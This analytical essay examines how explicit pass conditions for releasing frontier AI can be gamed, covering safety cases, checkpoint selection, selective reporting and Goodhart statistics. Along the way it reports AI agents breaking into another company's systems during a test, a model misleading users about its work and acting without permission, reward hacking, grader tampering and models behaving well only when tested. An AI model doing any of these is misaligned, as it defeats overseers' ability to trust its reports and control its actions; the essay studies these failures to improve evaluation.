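# Goodhart pressure on explicit pass conditions for deploying frontier AI

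## Pass conditions for deploying frontier AI and how they can be gamed

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the companies that build such models increasingly tie their release to stated requirements. A pass condition is a requirement that a model, or the argument for its safety, must meet before the developer deploys the model or trains it further. Most pass conditions contain a criterion, which is the measurable part, such as a test score, failure rate or threshold. A developer can meet a criterion by making the model safer, or by choosing training, a model or evidence that fits the wording without reducing the risk. Economists and social scientists have studied this second response for half a century, mostly in monetary policy and schools. Frontier AI developers have many opportunities to respond this way because they often run the tests,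 pick the model and write the criterion themselves.

### The parts of a safety case

Developers now attach many of these conditions to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once showed safety by following product design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole. With a safety case, the developer has to start from the presumption that the system is unsafe and argue that it is safe.

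Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They illustrate each with a sketch for an imaginary model, without claiming that the resulting case would be sound. The objective defines what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective is met. The sketch uses an inability argument, in which the model could not cause such harm even if it tried because its capabilities stay below certain red lines. The evidence includes an evaluation report with the script that produced it, the findings of outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities. The scope sets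 the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of better prompting and tooling, after which the developer must write a new one.

Unlike a set of test results, a safety case includes an argument about what the results imply for risk. A model's score on a biology exam can inform an estimate of deaths per year only if someone explains how the two are connected, and that explanation may be wrong.

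### From an argument to a pass condition

A hypothetical company wants to release an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The company's objective is to release an agent that won't seriously damage customers' systems. Nobody can measure that before release, so the company and its reviewers agree on a measurable condition instead, that the agent may be released if it takes harmful actions in under 0.1% of test runs. The company builds simulated workplaces and gives the agent 3,000 tasks in them. The agent passes if at most two runs are harmful.

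That figure justifies deployment only if the test tasks resemble real ones, the agent behaves the same way in both, and customers can tolerate the permitted rate. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a true rate just under 0.1% still means nearly a thousand harmful runs daily.

A more technical example shows how many links there can be. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the system through debates, in which two models argue over an answer and the training rewards them according to a judge's verdict. The criterion is an error rate, written ε, and the developer must defend four claims:

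1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which both debaters play close to their best strategies.
2. In such an equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

If any of the four fails, a small ε no longer implies safety. According to the sketch, no one can yet make a strong argument along these lines, partly because no one knows how to guarantee that a model has not held back some of its best strategies during training.

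Engineers turned to safety cases because following rules had become a substitute for thinking about the system, and adding a pass condition to a safety case reintroduces a rule. The rule is far easier to check than the safety case's argument, so a developer under deadline will give the rule most of the attention.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the meaning of gaming

A measure usually becomes less informative when people gain by meeting it. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is too strong in most cases, and evidence is needed to tell how much less informative a given measure has become.

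In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim, now called Campbell's law. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, he argued, the more the indicator attracts corruption and distorts the process it should monitor. His example was achievement tests, which may well be good indicators of what pupils have learned as long as teachers aim at general competence. Once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and also distort the education. In the invented company, the 0.1% figure becomes less informative and also distorts the safety work, because the team spends its months on the simulated workplaces when it could have looked for harms nobody has thought to simulate.

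Gaming means meeting a criterion in a way that does not reduce the risk it stands for, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Much gaming probably involves no lie. Suppose the agent takes harmful actions in five of its 3,000 runs. The team reads the five transcripts and excludes two because the simulated file system was broken, which is a fair reason. They discuss a third, borderline case and exclude it too. The agent passes with two harmful runs. Each decision is defensible on its own, but nobody checked the other 2,995 transcripts for harm that the automatic grader had missed, and nobody would have reopened any transcripts if the first count had been two. If the agent's risk is in fact unacceptable, the result is a false pass, though everyone involved may sincerely believe in it.

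### Four routes to a pass

A pass condition can be gamed through the training method. Suppose the company generates thousands of practice workplaces in the style of the test and trains the agent until it stops taking harmful actions in them. The agent may have learned to be careful in general, or only in workplaces of that kind, which look nothing like a customer's messy server. Training against known failures is ordinary engineering and should continue, but a real improvement would also appear on a held-out test, one whose items nobody used to train, tune or select the model. Ideally, the people who write that test would not have seen the practice material.

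A developer can also game the test by choosing which version of a model to submit. During training, it saves many versions, called checkpoints. Suppose a company has twenty, each with a true harmful rate of 0.2%, double the limit. A single checkpoint will average six harmful runs in 3,000 and has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests all twenty and submits the best, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 72%, assuming the results are independent, even though no checkpoint has become safer. Because checkpoints do differ, an honest company can still look for its best one. It would choose using one set of tasks, then report the result on a fresh set, whether or not the checkpoint passed.

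The company can also select which evidence to report. It tests the agent in five settings, and the rate is under 0.1% in four of them. In the fifth, tasks that last several days, the rate is 0.6%. Every number in the safety case is true, but it reports only four settings and calls the fifth exploratory. An honest company would have listed its tests beforehand and would report all the results. It could then fix the agent's behavior on long tasks. Or it could exclude those tasks from the scope of the safety case, which is a good response to a bad result if the company also blocks them in the product.

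The company might also reword the criterion. It might raise the limit to 0.5% or, less visibly, decide that a "harmful action" must do actual damage, so that an attempt blocked by the test environment no longer counts. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, complains that OpenAI's current guidelines do not count an attempt as an incident when something prevented it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Some criteria are bad and deserve revision, but a developer revising in good faith would announce the change before seeing the result it affects, give a reason that refers to the risk, and publish the score under both wordings.

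### The developer's optimization and the model's

All four routes depend on decisions that people make, but a model can also exploit a measure. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, the model may find an unintended way to collect the reward, such as tampering with the test meant to check its work. AI researchers call this reward hacking. A company can game a pass condition even if its model has never hacked a reward. A model that has learned to recognize tests can also produce a false pass for a scrupulous company.

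Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when someone is testing it, can compound with checkpoint selection. A checkpoint with this ability may behave better in the simulated workplaces than anywhere else. A developer who submits the checkpoint with the fewest harmful runs will then tend to pick that one, without knowing why it did so well.

Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, reports on models that often engage in "metagaming", its term for reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which surprised OpenAI because one would expect better behavior under observation. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. This is one company's account of one kind of behavior in its own models.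 But if the pattern is general, it is a problem for pass conditions in particular, because a test can rank models roughly correctly and still misstate how often they misbehave, and a fixed limit such as 0.1% depends on that rate.

### Why state conditions at all

Relying on judgment might reduce the gaming that explicit criteria invite, but it also makes violations harder to identify. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, came close to this approach. Under it, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This standard has no number to train against, but it also contains very little that a release could clearly violate. A developer with a finished model and a launch date can nearly always find a sense in which the risks are sufficiently small, even after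 it has decided to release the model.

Vague conditions help critics just as much. Someone who opposes every release can call any evidence insufficient, and without a stated standard the developer cannot show that it has done what was asked. A condition fixed in advance commits both sides, because the developer has said what would stop the release and the critic must either say what is wrong with the condition or accept the result.

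Buhl and colleagues also give some practical reasons for making the argument explicit. Reviewers can spot gaps in written reasoning, and when a safeguard stops working, they can see which claims depended on it. People who disagree can trace the disagreement to a particular claim or piece of evidence. Buhl and colleagues class "gamability" as a factor that could favor either approach, because specific rules may leave loopholes, while the review of a safety case is subjective and may sometimes let an inadequate one through. They also acknowledge an older criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, which the history of aviation and offshore oil supports in places.

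On this evidence, I think the better argument for explicit conditions is that they make gaming easier to detect. An outsider who knows the criterion and the test can rerun the test on new tasks, which is impossible with a condition like "sufficiently minimized", or ask how many checkpoints the developer tried.

### Conditions in late 2026

OpenAI has publicly moved furthest toward explicit pass conditions for deployment, and it did so under pressure. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 wording is due to be replaced.

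On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its first guidelines for safety cases in training. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. As The Indian Express noted, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. They recommend penalties for models that exploit their test environments, and blocking thresholds tied to how often a model recognizes that it is being tested.

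The operational rules bear more directly on the developer's own conduct. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes them. After a team finishes its safety case, another staff member writes a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the team must respond. Safety engineers call such a hole a defeater, meaning a specific reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the content. thezvi thought the full list would put the field far ahead of current practice, but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a list can include every known risk and still omit the one that matters.

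By November, part of this had become a requirement in practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI said every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. The link shows that somebody approved the case, but the quality of the approval still depends on the reviewers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, extends the idea to deployment. A model moves from research in sealed environments to use by employees and then by outside customers, and it must pass a safety review before each new stage. The company relies mainly on containment and monitoring at first, and more on the model's own alignment as access widens. Monitoring depends on monitorability, which is how reliably an overseer can detect unsafe behavior from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says it measures this before deployment. An internal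 advisory group "may" review the decisions and a board committee may oversee them, so it is unclear how many decisions get further scrutiny. That month the company also brought in four outside assessors and, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

These reviews can stop a product. In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed in internal tests. It misled users more often about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later versions from it. A better score from one of those versions would be equally consistent with a real repair and with the first of the four routes. If the new training had targeted the tests that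 GPT-6.1 Astra failed, those tests could not show which had happened.

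## Theory: what selection and optimization do to a criterion

When a model passes a test that its predecessor failed, the model may have improved, or the effort to pass may have made the test a less reliable measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways such effort makes a measure diverge from its goal. They start with a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly and so, like a pass condition, accepts every option whose measured value reaches a threshold.

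### Four mechanisms

An imperfect test is enough to cause regressional failure. A company that picks the checkpoint with the fewest harmful runs selects partly for caution and partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this happens with every inexact measure, so the practical question is how much luck contributed to the chosen checkpoint's result.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Suppose that among a company's past models, those with fewer alarming statements in their written reasoning also did less damage. The company now requires a model to have none. The models that pass may be ones that have stopped writing their reasoning down, and the earlier data contained no such models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this is hard to anticipate because under weak optimization there may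 be no sign that the measure will break down later. Ordinary luck, by contrast, can be estimated by testing the same models twice.

Causal failure comes from acting on the measure directly. Careful agents tend to warn the user before they delete files, so the number of warnings is a fair sign of care. If the company trains its agent to write the warning, the agent warns more often but deletes as many files as before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who drills general test-taking skills. Afterwards the pupils' results on two different tests probably correlate less, although the pupils may be no worse off.

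In adversarial failure, someone whose aims differ from those of the people who set the measure responds to it. If a company pays contractors for every harmful behavior they find and fix, the contractors earn the most by finding trivial ones. The model can also be the adversary. If it has aims its developer would reject and can recognize a test, it may behave well only during the test.

These mechanisms often occur together. For instance, picking the best of several checkpoints can reward both luck and evaluation awareness. Fresh test items would expose a lucky checkpoint but would do little to expose one that recognizes tests in general.

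### Retrying until something passes

The share of passing models that are unsafe depends on the test, the number of attempts and how many unsafe models the company produces. Suppose 1,000 training runs produce 800 safe models and 200 unsafe ones. A single test passes safe models 95% of the time and unsafe models 5% of the time. After one attempt each, 760 safe models and 10 unsafe models pass, so about 1.3% of the passing models are unsafe.

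Now the company lets each run submit up to 20 checkpoints, and the test errs independently on each. An unsafe run fails all 20 times with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it passes about 64% of the time. Nearly every safe run also passes. About 128 of the 928 passing runs, or 14%, are then unsafe.

| Attempts allowed per run | Unsafe runs that pass | Share of passing runs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
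| 1 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 20% |

With unlimited attempts, a pass carries no information, because the share of unsafe runs among those that pass is the same as before testing. The test is equally accurate in every row. An outsider who knows its error rates, but not the number of attempts, would put the risk at 1.3% when it is ten times that.

Independent errors are an extreme assumption. Checkpoints from one run share most of their training, so they probably share their flaws, including any that the test cannot detect. If the test made the same error on every checkpoint of a run, the share would stay at 1.3% despite retries. For a case in between, suppose that five of the 200 unsafe runs always pass because they have a flaw that no test task can detect. The other 195 pass by luck about 2.6% of the time on each attempt, which keeps the overall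 rate for one attempt at 5%. After 20 attempts, about 84 unsafe runs have passed, and they make up just under 10% of the passing group.

Correlated errors therefore make retries less harmful, but the remaining false passes are harder to catch. A second, independent test of the same kind would stop about 97% of the unsafe runs that passed by luck, but none of the five with the hidden flaw. Retries can also produce more false passes than independent errors would if engineers read the failed transcripts and train against them. Each attempt then makes the next one more likely to pass, whether or not the model has become safer. Statistical corrections for the number of attempts account for luck but not for this kind of learning.

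### How much of a winning score is error

Safety usually comes in degrees, and a company often wants the best of many candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional failure shows how safe its choice is likely to be. Applied here, the model treats a candidate's score S as its true safety V plus normally distributed noise X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

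The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Safety and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the winning score, about 1.8. More generally, the expected safety of a candidate with score s is

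s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the error had only a quarter of the variance of safety, it would supply a fifth of the score.

Selection still helps here. A safety of 1.8 is much better than the average of 0, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates would have a safety of about 2.7. But a pass condition is supposed to ensure a minimum level of safety. Suppose the company considers a safety of 3 the minimum and therefore requires a score of 3. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates will usually pass, yet a candidate that scores 3.5 has a true safety of 3 or more only about 4% of the time. The company is therefore very likely to release an unacceptable candidate, even though choosing the highest scorer was sensible.

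### Errors with heavy tails

The normal distribution is an optimistic assumption, because errors with a heavy tail are worse. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 forum post, explains the difference. Under a normal distribution, each further step from the mean is much rarer than the last. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. The most likely way to get a very high score is therefore to combine fairly high safety with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, a value that is already extreme can easily be more extreme still, so a very high score most likely comes from one enormous component, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail.

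Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when safety and error are independent, the effect of raising the required score without limit depends on their tails. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of safety, the average safety of the candidates that reach the score returns to the average of all candidates. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and safety has no upper limit, the average safety of those candidates instead grows without limit.

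The effect also appears with small numbers of candidates. Suppose safety is again standard normal, and the test measures 99% of candidates exactly, but the other 1% exploit a bug in the grader that adds 10 points to their scores. The error has nearly the same variance as in the normal model, so the correlation between score and safety is still about 0.7. With ten candidates, the top scorer has an average safety of about 1.4. With a hundred, there is a 63% chance that a candidate exploiting the bug wins, and the winner's average safety falls to about 1.1. Under normal error, it would have risen from 1.1 to 1.8. With thousands of candidates, the average would recover because the company would be choosing among many that exploit the same bug. If the error were truly heavy-tailed, however, larger samples would keep turning up bigger bugs, which would prevent this recovery.

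One remedy is to select less aggressively. *Embedded Agency* describes choosing at random from a trusted distribution, which keeps large errors improbable even if nobody knows where they are. In the bug example, the company could pick at random from its ten highest scorers out of a hundred. A flaw that 1% of candidates have would then appear in at most about 10% of its picks, and average safety would be about 1.6, well above the top scorer's.

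*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. If the goal has a fixed maximum and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the average value of the goal first rises as selection tightens, then falls back to where it started. For heavy-tailed errors, the paper suggests a limit on selectivity that depends on the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, a developer should select no more narrowly than the top 14% of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is rough, because harm can begin far later when the goal also has a power-law tail. In one of the paper's examples, it begins only when selection reaches about one candidate in four million.

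Training has a similar weakness. Developers often penalize a model for straying from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence, hoping to keep it where the reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can stay arbitrarily close to the original and still get an arbitrarily high average reward. Such a model almost always behaves as before, but very occasionally produces an output that the reward function scores enormously high.

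There is little evidence on how heavy these tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. On random text, the distribution was less clear for one of the two, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only small gains. These models were small even for 2024, and scoring a piece of text differs from testing an agent. An agent that tampers with its grader can go from a poor result to a perfect one in a single step, which is much more like the grader bug than like normally distributed noise.

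Most tests also have a maximum score, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. This gives only limited reassurance for deployment, because if no model can do better than zero harmful runs, the largest errors come from very unsafe models that also have zero harmful runs in the test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that the outcome then depends on whether the goal's good or bad extremes are more common. Safety probably has the longer tail on the bad side, since an agent can't do less than no damage but could do an enormous amount.

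### When errors depend on safety

The results above mostly assume that error is independent of safety. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found this implausible. The reviewer argued that a measure typically works in the familiar situations people chose it for and fails in others, and that a proposal clever enough to manipulate its judge would not produce random errors. The post also acknowledges that independence fails in real life, partly because more complicated plans are harder to evaluate.

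Assuming independent error also makes selection look safer than it is. Under that assumption, selecting on a test never leaves a company worse off on average than choosing at random, but without it selection can do so, even if the test is unbiased. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. Selecting ever harder on the measure then makes the goal worse without limit. In AI, the worrying candidates are those whose misbehavior and skill at passing tests have a common source.

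Light tails help somewhat. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds that if both goal and error have light tails, dependence between them does not change the type of Goodhart effect. This result concerns the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers, so it does not guarantee a high level of safety. Suppose a test measures very safe and very unsafe models exactly, but gives middling ones a normally distributed error with twice the spread of safety. The highest scores will then belong almost entirely to lucky middling models, so the company will mostly pass those however high it sets the threshold.

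### When further training starts to hurt

Selection picks among finished models, whereas training changes a model step by step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric account of when those steps become harmful. It represents each policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat walls. A reward function is a direction in this space, and reward increases as the policy moves that way. The true reward and the proxy, the measurable stand-in used for training, point in different directions, and the angle between them measures how far off the proxy is.

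Suppose an agent has six minutes per task. A unit of real checking takes two minutes, and a unit of reassuring comments takes one. The true reward counts only the checking, while the proxy counts both equally, so the directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are 45° apart. Training at first increases both activities, until the agent does two units of each and has used up its time. The proxy is then 4 and the true reward is 2. But giving up one unit of checking frees time for two units of comments, which raises the proxy by 1. Training therefore continues to replace checking with comments until the agent does no checking. The proxy is then 6, and the true reward is back to 0.

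As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, training that starts away from the walls improves the true reward at first. Each wall then forces a change of direction, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. This is more likely the further the proxy is from the true reward, and it becomes more likely as training goes on, because each new direction follows the proxy less closely.

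The proposed remedy is to stop training early. Progress on the proxy slows at every wall. In the example, it drops from 1.41 to 0.45 points per unit of distance traveled. The developer states the largest angle θ by which the proxy might differ from the true reward, and training stops once progress falls below sin θ times the rate possible without walls. With θ at 45°, the cutoff in the example is 1.0, so training stops at the wall, where the true reward is at its peak. A developer who knew that the proxy was within 18° of the true reward could continue, because no true reward within that angle would decrease along this wall.

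Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it also gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This happened because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within θ might start to fall, even though the actual reward would often have kept rising.

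For frontier AI, the difficulty is estimating θ, which measures how misleading the test might be. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expensive but reliable judgments, such as those of experts. But a company that could estimate θ with confidence would already have solved much of the problem, and if its estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Even without θ, the geometry suggests that the slow gains at the end of training, such as those that bring a harmful rate from just above a limit to just below it, deserve more suspicion than the quick ones at the start.

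### The case for a limit on optimization

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a "principled limit" on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. They say that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and that the objective never fully captures what the developer wants. Under strong optimization, that mismatch could make further progress on the objective harmful. Nobody can predict when this would happen, they argue, so continued optimization risks an irreversible loss of control. They suggest stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent.

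It is hard to dispute that a gap always exists, but a gap alone doesn't cause harm. In the normal model, half of the winning score is error, yet stronger selection still produces safer models. In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never fell. Maier and colleagues' argument that the gap leads to harm depends on the errors having heavier tails than the goal. They argue that this is plausible because the gap can grow in every respect that the objective leaves out. They acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and they don't measure the tails in real systems.

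Maier and colleagues' claim about the turning point is stronger, though it depends on what a developer can measure. The score alone won't reveal the turning point, but a separate, better measure may show the decline as it begins. Researchers have plotted such curves for language models. This method works for common, visible failures, but it works badly for the cases that worry Maier and colleagues most, which are rare disasters and models that behave well under every measure their developers have.

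Their remedy is hard to apply if nobody knows where the turning point is, because then nobody knows how early to stop, and a limit set too low gives up real improvements in safety. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is principled in the required sense only because it takes θ as given. The argument gives good reason to limit the pressure on any single criterion, for example by capping the number of submissions or by training on something other than the release test. It does not establish a general ceiling on how capable or how thoroughly trained a model may be.

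### When pressure is harmless

Some pressure wastes effort without reducing safety. If the agent in the example had separate time for comments and for checking, writing more comments would inflate its score without displacing any checking. If errors are normally distributed and independent of safety, choosing the highest score still improves safety, and the company only needs to discount the score. In the model with equal variances, it would have to require a score of 6 to get an average safety of 3.

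Pressure helps more when candidates differ greatly in safety and the test's errors are modest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the correlation between goal and score among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection tightens. This might apply to a company comparing many containment methods, a few of which reduce harm a hundredfold. The highest scores would then belong mostly to methods that work.

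The safest criterion is one that a developer can meet only by reducing the risk. In the retry calculation, an unsafe model would then pass 0% of the time instead of 5%. Even a thousand attempts would produce no false passes, and retries would give safe models that failed by bad luck another chance. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* mentions formal proofs as something that people can check efficiently, and a sound proof remains sound however many failed attempts came before it. A company might likewise require that its agent have no access to customers' payment systems. A team can meet that condition only by removing the access, so under pressure it will remove the access sooner.

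Such criteria tend to be narrow. An agent without access to the payment system could still persuade an employee to make the payment, and a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Even if the company is confident that it has met the condition, it still has to argue that the condition covers the risk.

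## Theory: when publishing a test helps and when it hurts

Publishing a criterion does no harm if developers can meet it only by reducing the risk. Most criteria can be met without doing so, and whoever sets the test therefore has to decide how much of it to reveal. Economists have studied this choice for exams, pay and bank supervision, mostly with small mathematical models that depend on a few assumptions. Several of those assumptions fit frontier AI poorly, because a regulator would be testing a few very large companies repeatedly.

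### Having a criterion, knowing it and publishing it

A test can be explicit in three senses: a fixed criterion exists, the developer knows it, or the public knows it. If the public knows the criterion, the developer almost certainly does too. But a regulator could tell only the developer, or it could write down a precise criterion and keep it secret until testing is over. *Stress Test Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2022) likewise separates revealing a test to banks from revealing it to the public.

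A developer that writes its own criterion knows what it is, so keeping it confidential doesn't make it harder for the developer to game, and it stops outsiders from checking the result. A test can be hidden from the developer only when someone else sets it, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator. Inside a company, one team can keep its test tasks from the people who train the model, but the same executives usually supervise both groups.

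A developer can also know part of a test, such as which harms it covers, the pass mark and how the regulator combines the results, without having seen any of the tasks. School exams often work this way, with a public syllabus and secret questions.

### What a criterion does to unmeasured work

A criterion can distort safety work even if its tasks are secret, as long as the developer knows roughly what they measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, open with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents worried, like Campbell, that teaching would be distorted, and expected curiosity and creative thinking to suffer. Both effects can occur because a reward increases effort and also redirects it toward what is measured.

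Suppose a safety team divides its time between reducing harmful actions on the release test, which the regulator measures, and looking for new kinds of harm, which nobody measures. Each activity is worth little without the other, so the benefit is the weeks spent on one multiplied by the weeks spent on the other. Without pressure, the team spends four weeks on each. Pressure to pass makes the team work longer, but for every two weeks the team adds to the test, it takes one from the search.

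| Pressure to pass | Weeks on the test | Weeks on the search | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Light | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Heavy | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Extreme | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A little pressure helps here because it brings in new effort. If the team had only eight weeks in total, each extra week on the test would take a full week away from searching, and the benefit would fall immediately, from 16 to 15 and then to 12.

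Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a building contractor when the customer can measure their punctuality but not their care. The job is worthless without care, and the contractor finds an hour spent on either equally tiring. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then moves all of the contractor's effort to punctuality, so the customer does best to pay a fixed fee. More generally, the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be.

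The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. A large developer can hire more people, so the tasks compete less than in the contractor's case, but experienced safety researchers, computing power and the weeks before a launch are all scarce. The result also depends on what the agent would do without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some amount of work and will divide it as their employer asks. For a developer, the equivalent of a fixed fee is permission to release without any condition, which works only if the company would do a fair amount of safety work anyway. If it would not, there is little unmeasured work for a pass condition to displace.

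A pass condition also differs from a bonus that rises with every point. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models agents who put in enough effort to be reasonably likely to pass, rather than always trying to raise their score. A developer comfortably below its permitted harmful rate can therefore return to other work, while one just above the limit may set all other work aside to get below it.

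Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should split the work, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and a second worker the other tasks with weaker incentives. A developer could likewise have one team prepare for the release test and another look for harms the test does not cover, as long as the second team's pay and promotion do not depend on the launch.

### When the developer should know the questions

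A regulator that cannot test everything must either announce what it will test or leave the developer to guess. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares an exam to a road where the police can watch only a few stretches. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If they keep it secret, drivers slow down everywhere, unless the chance of a fine is too small to deter them, in which case they speed everywhere.

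Suppose a regulator can test for three of ten kinds of harm, and fixing each kind costs the company $2 million. The regulator fines the company $5 million for each tested kind it has not fixed. If the regulator announces which three it will test, the company fixes those and ignores the other seven. If it keeps them secret, each unfixed kind has a 30% chance of incurring the fine, for an average cost of $1.5 million. That is less than the cost of the repair, so the company fixes nothing. In this example, announcing the tests raises the number of repairs from zero to three.

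With a fine of $10 million, the expected cost of leaving a harm unfixed rises to $3 million. The company now fixes all ten kinds of harm if the regulator keeps its choice secret, but only three if the regulator announces the questions. If each repair cost $4 million, the company would again fix nothing under secrecy, even with the higher fine. Lazear concludes that pupils who find learning difficult should be told exactly what the test requires.

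*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) makes a related case for concentrating enforcement at unpredictable times. It shows that short periods of unusually heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. A small regulator might similarly choose one kind of harm at random, announce it and test for it thoroughly, then move on to another.

Lazear's argument depends on how the expected penalty compares with the cost of compliance. A blocked release could cost a frontier developer far more than most repairs, which favors keeping the test secret. But if the company can fix whatever it failed and resubmit a week later, failure delays the release by only a week and also reveals the questions. Waiting to be caught is then the cheapest plan, unless the regulator tests for new kinds of harm on each attempt. For some dangers, such as a model that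 hides its aims, nobody yet knows a reliable repair. A vague threat of testing would achieve little in those cases, and the regulator would do better to name a specific, attainable precaution.

Uncertainty can also balance effort between tasks that the regulator does measure. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they could not know which part the examiners would choose. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models this idea. An agent works on two tasks and knows which is easier for it, but the person paying does not. If the agent knows the weight on each task, it concentrates on the easier one. Under an opaque scheme, a coin toss decides which task earns more, and the agent chooses how much effort to put into each before learning the result.

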